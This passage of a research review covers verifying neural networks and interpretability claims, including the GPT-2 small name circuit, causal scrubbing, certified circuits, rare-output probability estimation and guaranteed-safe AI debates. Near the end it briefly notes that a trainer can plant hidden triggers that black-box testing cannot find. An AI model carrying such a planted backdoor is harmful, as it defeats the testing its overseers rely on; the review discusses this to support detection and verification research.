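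The method still can't prove anything useful about the whole model. It gives meaningful bounds for single layers of ordinary units, but the researchers haven't completed the corresponding steps for attention or the layers that rescale values. The errors are also too large to carry through the network. The method was meant to remove the need for handwritten proofs, but it has much the same problem as they do.

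### Verifying a program instead

Tegmark and Omohundro propose avoiding proofs about weights by extracting the algorithm that a network has learned, writing it as an ordinary program and verifying the program. Michaud and colleagues (2024) automated the extraction step for very small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Gross and colleagues note that their transformers are significantly larger than those networks.

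For the largest-number networks, the extracted program would be one line that returns the maximum of the list. It is easy to prove, for example, that this program never returns a number smaller than the list's last number. That proof doesn't apply to the network, which gives wrong answers on thousands of lists and may break this rule on some of them.

Applying a proof about the program to the network requires showing how often the two agree. If they agree on every input, everything proved about the program's answers also holds for the network's. If they agree on at least 95.3% of lists, any property that all the program's answers have also holds for the network's answers on at least 95.3% of lists. The accuracy bounds of Gross and colleagues establish this level of agreement, so extracting a program doesn't remove the hard part of the proof.

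An engineer can avoid the problem by running the program instead of the network. The proof then covers the system in use, so it no longer matters whether the program and the network agree on every input. This works only if the program does the job well enough. If it captures only part of what the network has learned, the engineer has to choose between a verified program that performs worse and a network that the proof doesn't cover.

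## Claims about circuits in language models

The largest-number networks have an exact specification that fits in one line of code. Language models rarely do, so researchers who explain parts of them rely mostly on experiments. Some recent work adds proofs or statistical guarantees, but these are much weaker than a proof that a circuit computes a stated function.

### A circuit that picks the right name

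The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, claimed that part of the model carries out this procedure:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
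2. Remove any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which move information from earlier words to later ones. The claimed circuit consists of 26 of these 144 heads, in seven groups. Some heads detect that a name has appeared before. Inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and name movers copy the other name to the output.

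To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar. The full model scored the right name 3.56 points higher than the wrong one on average. With only the circuit running, this lead fell by 0.46 points, to 87% of the full model's.

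This figure is a poor measure of whether the explanation is complete. A simpler circuit that left out two of the seven groups came even closer, within 0.1 points of the full model. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because backup heads from one of the omitted groups began to copy the name instead.

A complete circuit should respond like the full model when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit did so when the heads were chosen at random, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 points between the two, nearly as large as the model's original lead.

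### What the specification leaves out

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates. For sentences from these templates, the task has an exact specification, which is to output the name that appears once. With 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects, for example, the templates would give 59.4 million sentences, few enough to test the model on all of them.

The model doesn't fully meet this specification, because it gives the wrong name a higher score than the right one in 0.7% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because its measure also requires the right name to score higher than every other possible next word.

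The specification covers only inputs that fit the templates. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^70 possible inputs of fifteen tokens, and for most of them nobody can say which next token is correct.

Wang and colleagues tested a small departure from the templates by adding a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. Their three-step procedure then removes both names and gives no answer, although a human reader would still expect Mary. The model gave John the higher score in 23% of these sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

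The care set of an inner component is just as hard to state. The 22-bit counter could hold about four million patterns, and an analyst could prove which of them it reached. An attention head in GPT-2 small receives 768 numbers for each token. Only combinations that some text produces can occur, and nobody has a simple description of them. A researcher who inserts artificial values therefore can't be sure the model would ever produce them. Even an average of real values may never occur.

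### Swapping values that should be interchangeable

Researchers can avoid some artificial values by taking replacements from another real input. Suppose someone believes that the inhibition heads pass on a single fact: whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name came second.
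2. Run it on a donor sentence, "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Anna gave a book to". The repeated name came first.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the inhibition heads' outputs with those from the donor sentence.
4. Compare the answer with the hypothesis. The heads now indicate that the first name is the repeated one, so the model should answer John.

If Paul had given the book, the two sentences would be equal under the hypothesis, and the answer should remain Mary. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the usual score for such tests, the proportion of swaps in which the network's answer matches the one the hypothesis predicts.

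Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of steps and assigns components of the network to each step. Working back from the output, a program replaces each component's value with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that should give the same result at that step under the hypothesis. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any input. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform about as well as before.

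The full method separates every path through the network, because one component can affect the output by several routes. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through or skip a layer of ordinary units. That gives 26 choices per layer, and 26^12, or about 10^17, paths in total. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths often makes this kind of test intractable.

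If a hypothesis passes, the network's average performance on the tested inputs doesn't depend much on the distinctions the hypothesis ignores. A wrong hypothesis can still pass, for several reasons.

The tests may never expose the error. Wang and colleagues found that the inhibition heads carry two signals, the position of the repeated name and, with a weaker effect, the name itself. With Anna and Paul as donor names, the second signal would steer attention away from a name that isn't in the original sentence, so the single-fact hypothesis would probably pass. A donor sentence with the same names in the opposite roles, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", would make the two signals conflict and could reveal the error.

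Averages can also hide errors. If a circuit recovers 200% of the model's lead on half the sentences and none of it on the other half, its average is 100%. A hypothesis that treats every difference between inputs as relevant allows no swaps, so it passes every test without explaining anything.

### Scores that depend on the test

Miller and colleagues repeated the test of the name circuit with small changes in method. Cutting the connections between components, instead of replacing whole components, gave substantially higher scores. The median was well over 100% when they cut connections only at the words the circuit specifies, although this version best matches the original claim. Replacing values at every word lowered the scores, as did taking the replacements from a single other sentence instead of an average. The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

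The way researchers average the results matters too, as an example with two sentences shows:

| | Full model's lead | Circuit's lead | Circuit as a percentage of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 89% or 137.5% |

Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's average lead gives 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave much higher scores for the same circuit, and that scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores can arise when the full model's lead is close to zero.

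The choice of test can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that a program had built from known code, so its algorithm was known. At each position in a text, it calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position. Replacing this connection's value with the value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but replacing it with zero destroys information that the network needs. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit only under the second test. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but all of them found the correct circuit once Miller and colleagues used the same type of replacement in the search as in defining the correct circuit.

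So a faithfulness score needs a precise description of the test, much as a disagreement rate needs a stated distribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) later reported that a component's measured effect varies greatly from input to input, and that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether name circuits carry over to new kinds of sentence. One search method, limited to 5% of GPT-2's connections, used sentences about two people to find a circuit. On the usual scale, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model, it scored a poor 0.07 on sentences of that kind and −0.62 on sentences about three people.

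According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a statisticians' review of open problems, researchers still have no agreed way to judge whether an explanation is complete, minimal or general.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a neural network verifier to prove that a circuit agrees with the network it came from. They join the network and the circuit so that both receive the same input, as in a miter. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, then tries to prove that their scores for the correct label differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input in a stated region.

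The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with a check on three sample images instead of a proof. They then used the verifier to count how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance when each input value could change slightly.

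| Task | Components in the network | Largest change to each input value | Sampled circuits within the tolerance | Components in the proved circuit | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 units | 0.01 | 19% | 16 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28% | 30 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 images | 72 filters | 0.015 | 47% | 19 | 50 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 0.005 | 10% | 7 | 3 minutes |

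The sampled circuits took less than a second to find and were only slightly smaller, but most stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the images. This is strong evidence that agreement on a few examples doesn't extend even to nearby inputs.

The proved circuits have narrow guarantees too. Each proof covers only the neighbourhoods of three images, with a tolerance of 2 points for digits and 5 for traffic signs. When the researchers allowed changes of 0.05 to the digits, the average circuit grew to 29 of the network's 31 units, so it explained very little.

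These first proofs set every removed component to zero. A second kind of proof lets the removed components take any values the network could produce on inputs in the region. This partly solves the problem of the unknown care set, because the verifier calculates limits on the possible values instead of sampling them. Depending on the task and method, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with ordinary replacement methods passed this test.

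Even perfect agreement doesn't single out one explanation. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy circuit that has two input bits, x and y, and outputs the XOR of six components:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | y |
| 2 and 3 | x |
| 4 and 5 | x XOR y |
| 6 | 0 |

The components in each equal pair cancel, so the output is always y. Component 1 alone computes y. So do components 2 and 4 together, since x XOR (x XOR y) = y. Both explanations are correct for every input and have no unnecessary parts, but they share no components. Choosing the smallest explanation would settle this case, but a short explanation may not best describe how the whole network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on neural network internals, treats it as an open question whether researchers should expect a single correct explanation.

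### Certificates for GPT-2

Exact verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so other researchers certify weaker statements by sampling. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address the instability of the search for circuits. In each of 1,000 runs, they delete each example sentence with a fixed probability and apply an existing search method to the rest. A component enters the final circuit only if the search selects it in nearly every run.

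If the required frequency is t, the component's place in the circuit is safe against adding, removing or replacing up to r examples, where r is

log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and t = 0.95, r is 1. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59, but each run then keeps only about 1% of the examples, so the original set must be large.

The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. On the name task, removing unstable components produced a circuit with 12.9% of GPT-2 small's connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary search. Both circuits gave the right name for every sentence tested.

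However, stability doesn't show that the circuit is correct, because a search method that ignored the examples and always returned the same arbitrary circuit would be perfectly stable.

Asiaee certifies average scores from swap tests instead. Researchers often check their results as they go and stop when the score looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval invalid. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results. For a name circuit with 13 heads, 357 tests were enough to certify with 95% confidence that the circuit recovers at least 95% of the model's lead on average.

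A circuit with only three name movers passed the same threshold after 840 tests. This is probably because the test ran the model on a sentence with the wrong names, then restored the circuit's values from the correct sentence. The name movers' restored values already contain the answer, so passing the test doesn't show how the model found it. Miller and colleagues warn that restoring values this way lets information reach the output through connections outside the circuit.

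The score also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which keeps extreme values from distorting the average but hides cases in which the circuit overshoots. Asiaee states that the method certifies a score under chosen conditions but can't show that the score measures the right thing. In tests, a simplified copy of a digit classifier agreed with the original in 99% of cases when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

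### Networks trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train a network that is easier to explain than an ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models whose training forces most weights to be zero, so each component has few connections. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar error on their training text. Switching off only a circuit's few components severely damaged performance on its task, which suggests that these models have few backup mechanisms for these tasks.

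*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the individual weights that remain, far more than in ordinary models. Both results are experimental. Fewer connections should give a verifier fewer terms to bound, but a small circuit still needs a specification before anyone can prove what it computes.

The four approaches support quite different claims:

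| Approach | Networks | What it covers | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | Image networks with 8 to 72 components | All small changes to three images | Circuit and network agree within a tolerance |
| Stable circuits (Anani and colleagues) | GPT-2 small and image networks | Example sets that differ by up to r items | The same components stay in the circuit, with 99.9% confidence |
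| Certified scores (Asiaee) | GPT-2 small and a digit classifier | An average over stated inputs and swaps | The score exceeds a threshold, with 95% confidence |
| Weight-sparse training | Specially trained language models | The tested tasks | Experimental evidence only |

### Outputs too rare to sample

The two certificates for GPT-2 concern averages and typical examples, but the most serious failures may be rare. If a model answers a billion requests a day, an output with a probability of one in a billion will occur about once a day. Random testing can put an upper limit on such a probability, as it can for faults in a circuit. But *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit often stays at zero when harm is rare, so the tester doesn't learn whether the failure exists.

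*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. The first, importance sampling, looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples them more often, and corrects for the extra sampling. Suppose a model fails exactly when the first token is one particular token out of 50,000, all equally likely. A program could choose that token half the time, which is 25,000 times as often as normal, and count each failure as 1/25,000 of a failure. In 1,000 tests, it would find about 500 failures, which count as 0.02 of a failure. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated probability of 1 in 50,000. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 tests would probably produce no failures.

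The second approach extrapolates from the network's internal values on ordinary inputs. Suppose a score follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model fails only if the score exceeds 6. A few thousand inputs are enough to estimate the curve, which gives a failure probability of about one in a billion without anyone having to find an input that triggers the failure. But if extreme scores are more common than the bell curve predicts, the estimate can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

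In tests on two small transformers with eight kinds of input, importance sampling had lower error than extrapolation. Its two versions had average errors of 2.2 to 3.3, compared with 3.8 to 6.1 for two versions of extrapolation. Always guessing the same probability gave errors of 6.5 and 6.9.

Both approaches have serious weaknesses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs and then estimates their probability as zero. Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody knows for real users' requests. The more successful version of extrapolation splits internal values into parts and treats the parts as independent, which they aren't in real models. It tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

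The 2026 paper proposes estimating the probability of the rare event in stages. If one input in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, nine stages give an estimate of one in a billion without a billion samples. The method still needs to find inputs that pass each threshold, so it may miss a failure that shows no sign until the exact trigger appears.

### Estimates calculated from the weights

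The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, is trying to calculate such estimates from a network's weights without running the network on samples. The simplest case is one ReLU unit. If its sum follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the unit's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Ten thousand samples would typically give this value to within 0.006, and one more decimal place of accuracy would take a hundred times as many.

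In a wide layer with random weights, the sums entering the next layer also roughly follow bell curves. A program can therefore track averages, spreads and corrections from layer to layer, much as a verifier tracks bounds. The program estimates typical behavior, whereas a verifier must allow for the worst case.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the Center shows in theory and in experiments that a calculation based on a network's structure can estimate its expected output much more efficiently than sampling. An MLP is a network with layers of ordinary units and no attention. The result covers wide MLPs at the start of training, while their weights are still random. The Center's researchers have also conjectured that such a calculation can match or beat any other method of estimation, but this is unproved.

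Training makes a network's weights depend on one another, and this dependence gives the network its abilities. A hidden trigger also relies on a special arrangement of weights, so an estimate that treats the weights as random could miss it. The estimates that Gross and colleagues suggested in place of worst-case bounds have the same weakness.

There is still a strong reason to look at the weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a behavior that no efficient tester can find just by choosing inputs and observing outputs.

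### Can anyone write the specification?

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI want proofs about what AI systems do in the world. In a typical proposal, people supply a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a specification of unacceptable outcomes. The AI system must submit each plan with a proof that, according to the model, the plan avoids those outcomes or makes them sufficiently unlikely. A small trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to understand the network that wrote the plan. LOCA similarly doesn't require trust in the language models that rewrite netlists. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to extract programs from networks and verify them has a similar aim.

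The advocates argue that testing can't rule out rare or planted failures, and that AI systems will make proofs much easier to write. They also say a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. For example, a controller for a power grid might only need to keep voltages and temperatures within stated limits.

Critics reply that the important specifications can't be written. "Don't harm anyone" has no formal definition, and no available model predicts how a sentence will affect its reader or how a new molecule will affect every patient. A proof is reliable only if the model behind it is accurate, and the proof checker can't detect a wrong model. Even Intel's specifications for signals inside the Core i7, which are far easier to write than a definition of harm, had gaps and mistakes that caused bugs to be missed.

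Advocates answer that a model can allow for ignorance by including many possible worlds, and that operators can stop the system when observations contradict all of them. Including more worlds makes the proof safer but harder to obtain, because a plan must work in every one. A model that includes enough worlds may rule out most useful plans.

The critics have the better case for general-purpose language models, because nobody has produced even a draft specification that covers their ordinary use. The advocates' case is stronger for systems with a narrow task and measurable limits, such as the small controllers whose safety certificates verifiers have already proved. Better explanations of circuits wouldn't settle the dispute, because even if researchers could prove exactly what a circuit in a language model computes, people would still have to decide whether the model should compute it. *Understanding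 AI from the Inside* notes that methods for studying a network's internals help people check and control it, while deciding how it should behave is a separate problem.
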